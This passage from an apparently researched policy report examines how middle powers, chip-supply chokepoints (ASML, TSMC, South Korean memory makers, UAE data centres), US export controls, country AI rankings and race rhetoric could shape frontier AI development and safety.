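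Leicht's main reason is political. He thinks the Brussels Effect works best when few people are paying attention, because civil servants can then settle technical rules before presidents take an interest. AI is now too prominent for that. If an EU rule became costly for an American company, he expects the company to ask Washington for help and the EU to give way.

He also thinks the attempt does harm. American safety advocates have to keep denying that they want to import European regulation. Advocates in middle powers lose influence at home because they seem to want their country to use its limited leverage on the rest of the world's problems.

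Leicht would rather they helped their governments prepare for AI systems that other countries build. Criminals may target rich countries that have neglected their defences. If American AI replaces French or Canadian workers, France and Canada may struggle to tax the companies that profit. A country that feels threatened enough might start a war, or try to stop AI development by cutting off supplies.

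Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, propose a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Middle powers could start it without the United States or China. Members would stop selling AI hardware to countries outside the agreement and stop buying AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, penalties would rise in agreed steps from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

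The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The EU has 16% of the output but less than 6% of the population. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would still leave the coalition with under 10% of the population. It would therefore need India, or several other populous countries that have their own reasons to want cheap AI.

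Leicht calls the proposal admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but he thinks no government would accept it, because it offers no way out if it starts to fail and each member would gain by breaking the agreement. If nine countries stopped selling a component and a tenth kept selling it, the tenth could take the whole market.

Conjecture and ControlAI could reply that preparing for deployment won't help if the technology kills everyone. They also think that whoever automates AI research first will gain a lead that keeps growing. In that case, a middle power that doesn't resist is betting that its chosen superpower will keep the technology under control and respect smaller countries afterwards. They admit that timing is a weakness in their plan, since a superpower that expected total victory might accept even complete isolation.

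Their plan uses the same system for checking compliance as a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. However, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead the coalition. That would remove the need to coerce them, but how to persuade them to lead it remains an open question.

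Forethought, a research organisation, suggests something in between. Middle powers would keep their economic leverage by building factories, robots and semiconductors, and those with nuclear weapons would keep the ability to strike back after an attack. They would then press for any superintelligence to be trained to refuse to crush other countries. This would require less of the United States than a ban, but a government willing to crush its allies might not agree to train its AI that way.

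Leicht is more persuasive than Conjecture and ControlAI about what middle powers will agree to in the next few years, but less persuasive when he treats almost any attempt to influence development as hopeless. OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's tests without any threat from the British government. His prediction about Brussels will be tested only if the Commission orders an expensive change and Washington objects. So far the Commission has only asked for information, which costs the companies little.

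His preparations are useful under a wider range of assumptions, since better defences against hacking would help with or without the treaty, but they would help least in the scenario that Conjecture and ControlAI fear most.

### An allied frontier model

A middle power could also try to develop frontier models itself. The EU took a small step toward this in October 2025, when Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen announced competitions to develop such models in Europe (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*).

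In a June 2026 interview, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could build a competitive frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. His ideal group is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. He expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost.

These countries could afford $125 billion a year, which is roughly 0.4% of their combined output and about the share of American output that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. But a wartime government paid for the Manhattan Project, and Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay for something so speculative with no clear way to earn the money back.

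The project would also depend on the United States, even though its purpose is to reduce that dependence. Leicht thinks it would need about 3 million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and American coding agents to help its engineers at the start. The American government could block both, or retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. To prevent that, the allies might have to threaten to withhold supplies of their own, such as chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML.

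Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, and would prefer middle powers to make themselves useful to the American AI industry in exchange for reliable access to its models. But he thinks only an allied model would fully protect them from losing that access, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 did in June. Forethought doesn't recommend the attempt, because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

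Another builder could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two teams choose total safety when no team knows how capable any team is, µ = 1 and enmity is 0.5. Adding a third team lowers their safety level to 1 / (0.5 × 3), or 0.67, and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. Leicht has criticised safety advocates for opposing European AI projects because of this risk. The model gives him some support, because all three teams would still choose total safety if enmity were no more than a third. An allied project would therefore be less dangerous if it stayed on good terms with the Americans, which would be difficult if it had to threaten their chip supply to get started.

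## Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates: supplying what developers need

No frontier model since 2023 has come from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). But American developers run their models on chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines and fits with South Korean memory. The UAE is offering those developers power, land and money for more data centres.

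In the hypothetical race earlier in this report, actor C had only a 2% chance of being first but mattered nearly as much as the runner-up, because it made something both leaders needed. C controlled a chokepoint, an input that developers need and only a few suppliers can provide. A real supplier matters in the same way only if its government could use the chokepoint to change what developers do.

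### From design to data centre

AI chips are usually designed in California by Nvidia or a rival, using software mostly from American companies. Nvidia has no factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others.

Foundries print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*). ASML (2026) reported €38.8 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025, about 14 months of sales at that year's rate. Most of the orders from the last three months of 2025 are for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*, so those buyers will wait between one year and a little over two.

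TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips. It had a record 72.5% of foundry sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, a news service. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts Samsung second, with 7% in the first quarter. Using a broader definition of the industry that includes companies making their own chips, Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share to be 44% this year.

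The 72.5% figure understates TSMC's importance for AI because it includes older and simpler chips. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* says no other foundry makes the most advanced chips in competitive volumes. TSMC's production lines for those chips were running at full capacity in the second quarter, so a new customer would have had to wait.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung dominate this market. In the second quarter they had 50% and 33% of it, while the American company Micron had 18%, according to SamMobile (2026). (Shares are rounded.) Lapedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, thought suppliers had already sold everything they could make in 2026.

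| Step | Main suppliers | Share | How long buyers wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | one to two years for most orders from late 2025 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of foundry sales | no published figure, but advanced lines are full |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 83% | no published figure, but 2026 supply seems to have sold out |
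| Power and sites | many countries, including the UAE | small for the UAE | often years for a grid connection in the United States |

The suppliers also depend on each other. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that memory manufacturers now provide most of ASML's revenue. If the Dutch government stopped exports of EUV machines, South Korean companies would suffer well before any AI developer in California.

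### Three tests for a supplier

A large market share doesn't always give a government influence. Three questions help to show whether a supplier is an important actor:

1. How long would its customers take to replace it?
2. Can its government act without another state's consent?
3. Would using the leverage hurt the supplier more than the target?

TSMC's own expansion gives some idea of how long it would take to replace its chip production. It announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began making chips there in volume in late 2024, about four and a half years later, even though it already knew how to make them. EUV machines would take longer to replace. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chip-makers didn't use the technology in volume until about 2019. A competitor starting today could learn from ASML's experience, but it would still need hundreds of specialised suppliers.

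Some of these threats would work faster than others. Switching off the power stops a data centre at once. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, developers could keep using the ones they had, but couldn't add more. A ban on new EUV machines would work more slowly still, since foundries would carry on using their existing machines. ASML could speed up the effect by also withholding spare parts and engineers.

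The effect on the race might be smaller than people expect. Suppose a year without Taiwanese chips made American developers miss one doubling of their compute, while Chinese developers' compute grew as planned. An estimate by the think tank IFP implied that each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months, so a seven-month American lead would shrink to just under four. That would alarm Washington, but American companies would still be ahead.

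The result of the second test depends on whether a supplier is selling or refusing to sell. A Taiwanese company often needs American permission to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese customer, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to turn away an American customer, because export law can forbid a shipment but can't require one. Washington could retaliate against a refusal, which is part of the third test.

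### How American law reaches foreign factories

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before they send certain goods abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the controls of 7 October 2022, which cover advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These controls have left Chinese developers short of compute.

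The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict sales of chips made abroad, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It applies American law to a foreign-made item if the manufacturer used particular American technology or software, or a machine that is itself a product of such technology. The rule can cover an item that has no American parts and never enters the United States. The seller needs an American licence to send a covered item to a restricted country or company. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule can cover nearly every advanced chip.

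US export controls can force a supplier to give up a major customer. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until May 2020, when the United States tightened its controls to cover chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments that September, ending one of the most valuable business relationships in Taiwan.

BIS extended the rule again in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the new version covered more goods made outside the United States and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands and Japan got exemptions from the new equipment provisions because they had similar controls, while South Korea and Taiwan did not get exemptions.

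American officials also have a say in whose designs a foundry can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out checks for foundries and chip-packaging companies. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires them to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved list or qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorized, although those in Taiwan can. An Israeli start-up that isn't on the list may therefore need a US licence before TSMC can deliver its chips.

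The November rule also covers computing power rented over the internet. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need new American authorisation if their owner starts renting them out in this way.

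Washington's authority here is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say export law didn't cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A court might agree with BIS's earlier position, but a foreign data centre operator that wants more Nvidia chips next year has a strong reason to comply without suing.

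### How the Dutch restrictions came about

The Dutch government began restricting ASML's exports to China by stopping a single sale. In 2018 it gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but American officials lobbied against the shipment. The government didn't renew the licence when it ran out in 2019, and no EUV machine has legally gone to China.

ASML could still sell China its older deep ultraviolet machines, which can make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer prints each layer several times. In October 2022, the United States stopped its own equipment companies from supplying advanced Chinese factories. Dutch and Japanese competitors could still supply them, so the U.S. government pressed both countries to adopt similar restrictions. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but didn't publish it.

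In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that companies would need licences to export the most advanced deep ultraviolet machines. She cited national security and didn't name China. The requirement took effect that September.

The United States went further than the Dutch in October 2023, when it revised its export rules to claim authority over two older ASML models if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The rules exempted machines from countries that controlled those models themselves. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the two models to its own list, so that ASML would apply for licences to The Hague instead of Washington.

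The Dutch took years to agree and kept the right to decide on each licence, so they did more than obey. But they kept that right by adopting roughly the restrictions that Washington wanted. Someone trying to prevent those sales would have needed support from both governments, so it would be wrong to credit each with the whole effect.

### The American attempt to rank countries

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country by how easily it could buy advanced AI chips.

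| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Britain | almost unrestricted |
| 2 | most other countries, including the UAE, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | about 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027 by default, with more for trusted companies and governments that made agreements |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | almost none |

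The main criteria for the tiers were how closely a country worked with the United States and how likely chips were to leak from it to China, so a country's tier doesn't show how important it is. Ireland and New Zealand were in the top tier, although they make no essential part of an AI chip, while China was in the bottom tier because it mattered so much. The three countries that supply the chips were all in the top tier, but so were several of their neighbours that have no such leverage.

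The default limit was also the same for small and large countries. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the first tier and 17 in the second, even though the EU has a single market. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken America's competitive position. A government that could buy only a limited number of American chips might turn to Huawei.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners. People often say the Trump administration rescinded the rule then, but the formal rescission came with the rule of 19 November 2026.

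No new three-tier list replaced it. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of chips ending up in China. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence. Washington now pays more attention to the customer and less to the country, so an American company in Malaysia may find it easier to get chips than a Malaysian one.

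### The Gulf data centres

The UAE offers electricity and the ability to build quickly. In May 2025 it announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned 5 gigawatts of data centres, though much less has been built so far. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest outside the United States.

| Data centres | Capacity | Status |
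|---|---|---|
| All those in the UAE in 2025 | about 0.34 GW in average use | operating |
| First part of Stargate UAE | 0.2 GW | due in 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 GW | under construction |
| The whole campus | 5 GW | on paper beyond the first phase |

The first row comes from an estimate, reported in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), that the country's data centres used 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. At full load the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of what the country uses now. To meet this demand, the UAE is building a solar and battery project that will supply a steady gigawatt from 2027, and a gas plant that will supply another.

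It is uncertain whether the first 0.2 gigawatts has opened. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes it as almost finished and quotes an executive who said work on the site had never stopped. But The National's columnist wrote in late October that it was unclear how far construction had got.

The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says officials now expect to spread the later phases across several sites and may put some of them underground. Separate sites would be safer but more expensive, since each needs its own grid connection and cooling. They would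 also be less suited to large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the campus, and American companies will help to run it. The computing power is for American cloud companies and other approved providers. Emirati or American companies may own the chips, but the US government decides who can receive them.

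Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists who has been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence since July 2026: UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* adds that G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

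The UAE's law therefore covers the land, the buildings and the power supply, while American export law still applies to the chips abroad. G42 would need American authorisation to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even if the UAE's government approved.

In return for its access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* describes the investment as a commitment to match the UAE's spending at home with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States.

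### How the four countries do on the tests

The replacement times below are rough judgements, and they assume that the buyer is the United States.

| Country | Time to replace | Freedom to act | Who would suffer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | a decade or more | runs its own licensing, under American pressure | unclear, but Taiwan and South Korea would suffer before American developers |
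| Taiwan | about five years | can refuse to sell, but relies on the United States for arms | Taiwan |
| South Korea | several years | can refuse to sell, but relies on American troops and tools | probably South Korea |
| UAE | one to three years | little, because the chips are American | the UAE |

Of the four countries, the Netherlands has the strongest position. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV lithography machines. The Netherlands also has its own export controls and is exempt from some American ones. It is still vulnerable to US retaliation, since ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. The Dutch could also hardly aim an embargo at OpenAI alone, because they would have to cut off TSMC, which would then have trouble supplying all its customers.

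Taiwan could do the most damage in the first few months, but it is the least likely of the four to try. China claims the island, and a Taiwanese government that cut off American companies would risk losing the support of the United States, its main protector. Taiwan may matter more because of what others could do to it, since a Chinese blockade could stop chip exports whatever the Taiwanese government decided. Someone who wants to prevent a sudden shortage might therefore do better to work on avoiding a war than on Taiwanese AI policy.

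South Korea's position looks similar but weaker. If it stopped exports, American developers could still buy from Micron, whose 18% share would go to the highest bidders. South Korea's companies also run large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 Washington replaced the companies' standing permission to import that equipment with yearly approvals, which gives it an easy way to punish them.

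The UAE currently fails all three tests. Its campus would be useful to American companies that face long waits for power at home, but they could build elsewhere in a few years. The National cites a forecast that data centres worldwide will need over 250 gigawatts more than grids can supply by 2030. The full campus would meet 2% of that shortfall. If the UAE switched off a data centre in a dispute, it could lose access to the chips for the next one. Its money might give it more influence, because it could buy shares in the developers, but other investors want to do the same.

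None of the four seems to have used its position to make AI safer. The restrictions so far have aimed to keep technology from China. A supplier could in principle refuse to serve any company that wouldn't let outsiders test its models, which would burden the customer far less than an embargo. The US government would also find such a demand easier to tolerate, especially if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea made it together.

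### Turning supply into lasting influence

Forethought thinks middle powers' main advantage is that the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. It thinks they should insist in return on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with similar access for their armed forces.

Forethought suggests several ways to deter a refusal. Middle powers could host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. They could use so much American AI that developers would lose a lot of money by cutting them off, or invest heavily in the developers. They should also build a relationship with China so that they have an alternative to the United States. Ultimately, this means threatening to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead, which Forethought admits is far from anything governments would consider today.

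Much later, allies might demand kill switches on American data centres. These would let them destroy the computers running a superintelligence if the United States obtained one and then stopped sharing.

The weakest part of this plan is the threat to supply China. Taiwan can't credibly threaten to side with a government that wants to take it over. South Korean and Dutch companies would defy American export law by supplying China, and they would need to replace their American tools and parts before the United States cut them off. The UAE has already given up its AI ties with China to get American chips, so it no longer has the alternative that Forethought wants middle powers to keep. A threat to stop supplying the United States would be more credible, though carrying it out would still be a drastic step for an ally.

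Forethought acknowledges that it would be hard to check that a superintelligence would refuse to crush other countries. Besides inspecting the model, inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could retrain it, switch it off or defeat it with another system. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. It also concedes that stronger middle powers could make wars and dangerous races more likely.

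A common objection is that leverage fades because customers look for substitutes, especially after a threat, and there are some early signs of this. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) says Intel and Samsung both brought products made with 2-nanometre technology to market before TSMC. China's CXMT raised its share of ordinary computer memory from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

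Neither sign is very strong. Selling one advanced product isn't the same as making millions of AI chips, and CXMT's gains are not in high-bandwidth memory, where South Korea's share rose from 79% to 83% between the first and second quarters of 2026. So for now, American developers are becoming more dependent on South Korea.

Forethought wants middle powers to act soon whether or not substitutes emerge, because it expects the United States to pull so far ahead, economically and militarily, that its allies' threats will matter less each year. It suggests they start now with smaller demands, such as seeing the specifications for how powerful models in the American government should behave.

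The best time for a supplier to use its leverage depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose Taiwan made a serious threat in 2027, and the United States responded by starting to replace TSMC, which took five years. If transformative AI arrived in 2029, Taiwan would still have most of its leverage. If it arrived in 2035, Taiwan would have lost its leverage three years earlier. A supplier that expects a long wait has good reason to keep its customers comfortable and dependent. One that expects a short wait has more reason to make demands now, but it would have to threaten an action that takes effect quickly. A Dutch ban on new EUV machines in 2027 would hardly affect the chips available in 2028, whereas a ban on spare parts might.

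## From importance to attention: India, country rankings and the cost of naming a rival

Even when people agree on which actor is most important, the next person may do more good by working on another.

### Where the next person does the most good

Of the three hypothetical actors from earlier in this report, A was the likely winner and had an importance score of 8.36. B, the runner-up, scored 3.40, and C, a supplier with almost no chance of being first, scored 3.14. Suppose 600 people already work on A, 60 on B and 20 on C.

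The first people to work on an actor can take the most useful jobs, so later ones usually add less. A simple assumption is that returns fall in proportion to the number at work:

value of the next person = importance / number already at work

| Actor | Importance | People already at work | Value of the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.36 | 600 | 0.014 |
| B | 3.40 | 60 | 0.057 |
| C | 3.14 | 20 | 0.157 |

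Only the ratios between these values are meaningful. One more person working on C does about 11 times as much good as one more person working on A, even though A is more than two and a half times as important.

Even so, if a funder could reassign all 680 people from scratch, the same rule would put the fewest on C: 382 would go to A, 155 to B and 143 to C, in proportion to their importance. A's share would fall from 88% to 56%. C's advantage also shrinks as people join it, and after about 35 more, the next person would do as much good on B.

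The assumption about returns matters a lot. If the value of adding one person fell only with the square root of the number already working, C would be about twice as good a choice as A, instead of 11 times as good. If that value didn't fall at all, A would be the best choice. Returns might even rise at first, because a field of 20 people may be too small to train newcomers or get officials' attention.

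Low tractability or poor personal fit can also reverse the order. Tractability here means the share of the calculated value that a typical newcomer could achieve under present conditions. It should cover only practical obstacles, such as a lack of open jobs, because the importance score already allows for how far work through a government could shift a project. Personal fit is how effective one particular person would be compared with that typical newcomer. For an American lawyer, the figures might look like this:

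| Actor | Value of the next person | Tractability | Her fit | Value of her work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.014 | 100% | 100% | 0.014 |
| B | 0.057 | 50% | 40% | 0.011 |
| C | 0.157 | 20% | 40% | 0.013 |

A is the slightly better choice for her. With these numbers, C is better than A for anyone who would be at least 9% as effective there as on A. That threshold is low, but someone who doesn't speak the language and can't legally work for the government might not reach it.

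### Whether India deserves more attention

Stanford University ranks India third in AI, behind the United States and China. But India has no frontier developer. Organiser's *India vaults to global AI top three, overtakes UK & South Korea* (2025) reports that the country has no leading foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, and depends on foreign breakthroughs. India has pledged $1.25 billion for AI, which is 0.25% of the $500 billion that Anton Leicht thought a group of allies would need to build a competitive frontier model.

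The argument for working on India anyway starts with how neglected such work is. Podar's *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters* (2025) says that few people work on AI governance anywhere in the Global South (roughly, the developing countries), so even small efforts could affect what a country does. Strategic Foresight Group's *India's AI Gambit* (2026) calls for India to take a leading role in governing AI worldwide.

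India could affect other countries' projects in several ways:

- It is a large market. According to The Indian Express' *India has 50K-strong AI talent pool but leads world in net outflows* (2026), more than 80% of Indian employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, compared with 58% worldwide.
- It trains researchers who work elsewhere. Stanford counted 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, second to 220,520 in the United States, and found that India lost more of them to other countries than anyone else did. Most went to the United States.
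- It can bring rivals together. India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, and The Asia Group, a consultancy, says 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, China and the European Union.
- It has enough people to make or break some agreements, such as the treaty against superintelligence that Conjecture and ControlAI propose.

Stanford's count of researchers probably misses many Chinese researchers, so India may not really be second. The count puts China below Germany, which came third with 48,520, even though China published more AI papers than any other country in 2023.

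Each of these routes has a weakness. India attracted $4.09 billion of private AI investment in 2025, compared with $285 billion for the United States, and its many users don't necessarily bring in much revenue. The Indian government also has little influence over researchers who have moved to California, and someone who wants to influence them could do it there. The declaration is voluntary, and no country has adopted the treaty.

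A more basic objection is that Indian officials may not want to use their influence to address catastrophic risk. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* says such risks are low on most developing countries' agendas because they worry more about getting access to AI. It describes a proposal by the researcher Velasco and her co-authors for two sets of talks, one among a small group of leading countries and companies on the safety of advanced AI, and one among a broader group on its public benefits. If governments adopted this plan, India might end up in the broader group.

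Singh and Ravindran (2026) dispute the claim that the Delhi summit turned attention away from frontier risks. But even if Indian officials care about these risks, the summit has not yet changed what any developer does.

The earlier formula can show how neglected India would have to be for the next person to choose it over A. Suppose India has no chance of being first, but work through its government could shift whichever project wins by 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the effect A and B could have on each other's projects. India's importance is then 0.2. The next person working on A is worth 0.014, so India is the better choice only if 14 or fewer people already work on it. If work through India's government could shift the winner by a whole point, that limit would rise to 71 people.

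More than 14 people probably work on AI governance in India, though the number who work on catastrophic risk could be much smaller. So neglect alone is a weak argument for moving there. The argument is much stronger for someone who has found a decision that Indian officials will make, that would affect a leading developer, and that nobody else is working on. Indian citizens who already know the officials should also weigh the argument differently from foreigners who would first have to find them.

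### How country rankings are made

India's third place comes from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines many statistics into one score for each country. The 2024 edition covered 36 countries and used 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars such as research, economy, education and public opinion (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*).

The team first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

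score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The best country always gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The team then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and another of the pillars. A country with no data for an indicator gets the median value, so the team assumes it is typical.

Three of the 2023 indicators show how this works, assuming for simplicity that the lowest country had zero on each and that all three count equally.

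| Indicator, 2023 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models (61 and 15) | 100 | 24.6 |
| Private investment ($67.22 billion and $7.76 billion) | 100 | 11.5 |
| AI patents granted (China had nearly three times as many) | about 33 | 100 |
| Average | 77.7 | 45.4 |

Giving patents about two and a half times the weight of each of the other indicators would move China ahead of the United States in the ranking, without any change in either country.

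Somebody therefore has to choose the weights. Four senior members of the Stanford team each chose weights, and the team used the median for each indicator and pillar. They thought education and responsible AI were relatively important, but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries poorly. Users can set their own weights, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes can greatly shift the rankings of countries below the top few.

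The choice of indicators also affects the ranking. According to AI Spectrum India, the 2025 edition cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23 and combined education, workforce and diversity into a single talent pillar. Business Standard's *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026) lists that edition's 2024 scores as 78.6 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India.

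Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) describes India as leaping from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024. But the tool's 2024 edition had put India fourth in 2023, so Stanford seems to have later revised India's 2023 rank down by three places. The revision also moved Britain from third to sixth. Compared with the 2023 rank Stanford first published, India rose by one place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says an update is due by the end of 2026, which could change the ranks again.

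India ranks high largely because of its workforce. Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) says India came first in AI hiring and in AI skills, which Stanford measures by what people put on their LinkedIn profiles. It came second in software projects on GitHub and in how positively people discussed AI on social media. These results suggest that India will use AI widely, which Jeffrey Ding thinks matters most for prosperity, but they provide very little evidence about whether India could make OpenAI test a model.

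Other rankings use different measures. The fifth Global AI Index, published in 2024 by the British news outlet Tortoise Media, compared 83 countries on 122 indicators of investment, innovation and implementation. SecurityInformed explains that the index counts both a country's total capacity and its capacity relative to its population and economy, which helps small, rich countries. ICRIER, an economic research institute in Delhi, ranks India fourth, behind the United States, China and Singapore, according to The Pioneer's *India ranks 4th globally on AI performance; 5th in digital economy rankings*.

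Better weights wouldn't make these rankings a good guide to who could change the outcome. In Stanford's ranking for 2023, the United Arab Emirates came fifth and the Netherlands wasn't in the top ten, although the Netherlands has far more leverage over AI developers. Luxembourg scored 26.25 on economic competitiveness, close to China's 27.09, and Belgium came third on policy and public engagement.

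An average also lets a country's strength in one area offset a weakness in another, but real developers can't make up for a missing input this way. A company without chips won't train a frontier model however many papers its country publishes, and a supplier that controls a chokepoint can matter a great deal with hardly any papers. The relevant statistics behind the rankings, unlike the total scores, are still useful for deciding where to recruit researchers or look for partners.

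### When calling it a race helps to start one

A judgement about which country matters can change how that country behaves. If American officials decide that China is their rival in a race, they may speed up AI development, and Chinese officials who see this may do the same.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and talk of one could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

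His argument works best if the competition is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to. Suppose racing is worth 2 to a country whatever its rival does, while holding back is worth 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. If p is the chance that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 2 when p is below 50%.

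An official who puts p at 40% will hold back. If a lobbyist persuades the official that p is 60%, the country will race, even though its rival has done nothing new. The rival's officials then have good reason to raise their own estimate, and the lobbyist's false claim becomes true. This couldn't happen in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would already be racing.

Companies have certainly used the claim to get what they want. Transformer, whose account draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives several examples:

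- In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests. It warned that the bill would let China take the lead.
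- OpenAI's comments on the federal AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data.

Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

The idea came partly from lobbyists, but officials under President Biden also seem to have taken it from think tanks that worried about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy funded two of those think tanks and is the main funder of Transformer. People who try to work out which country matters most, even for good reasons, can therefore add to the problem.

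There is less evidence about the effect on China, and the best comes from Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the United States published its Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it describes how a self-fulfilling prophecy would work from the Chinese side.

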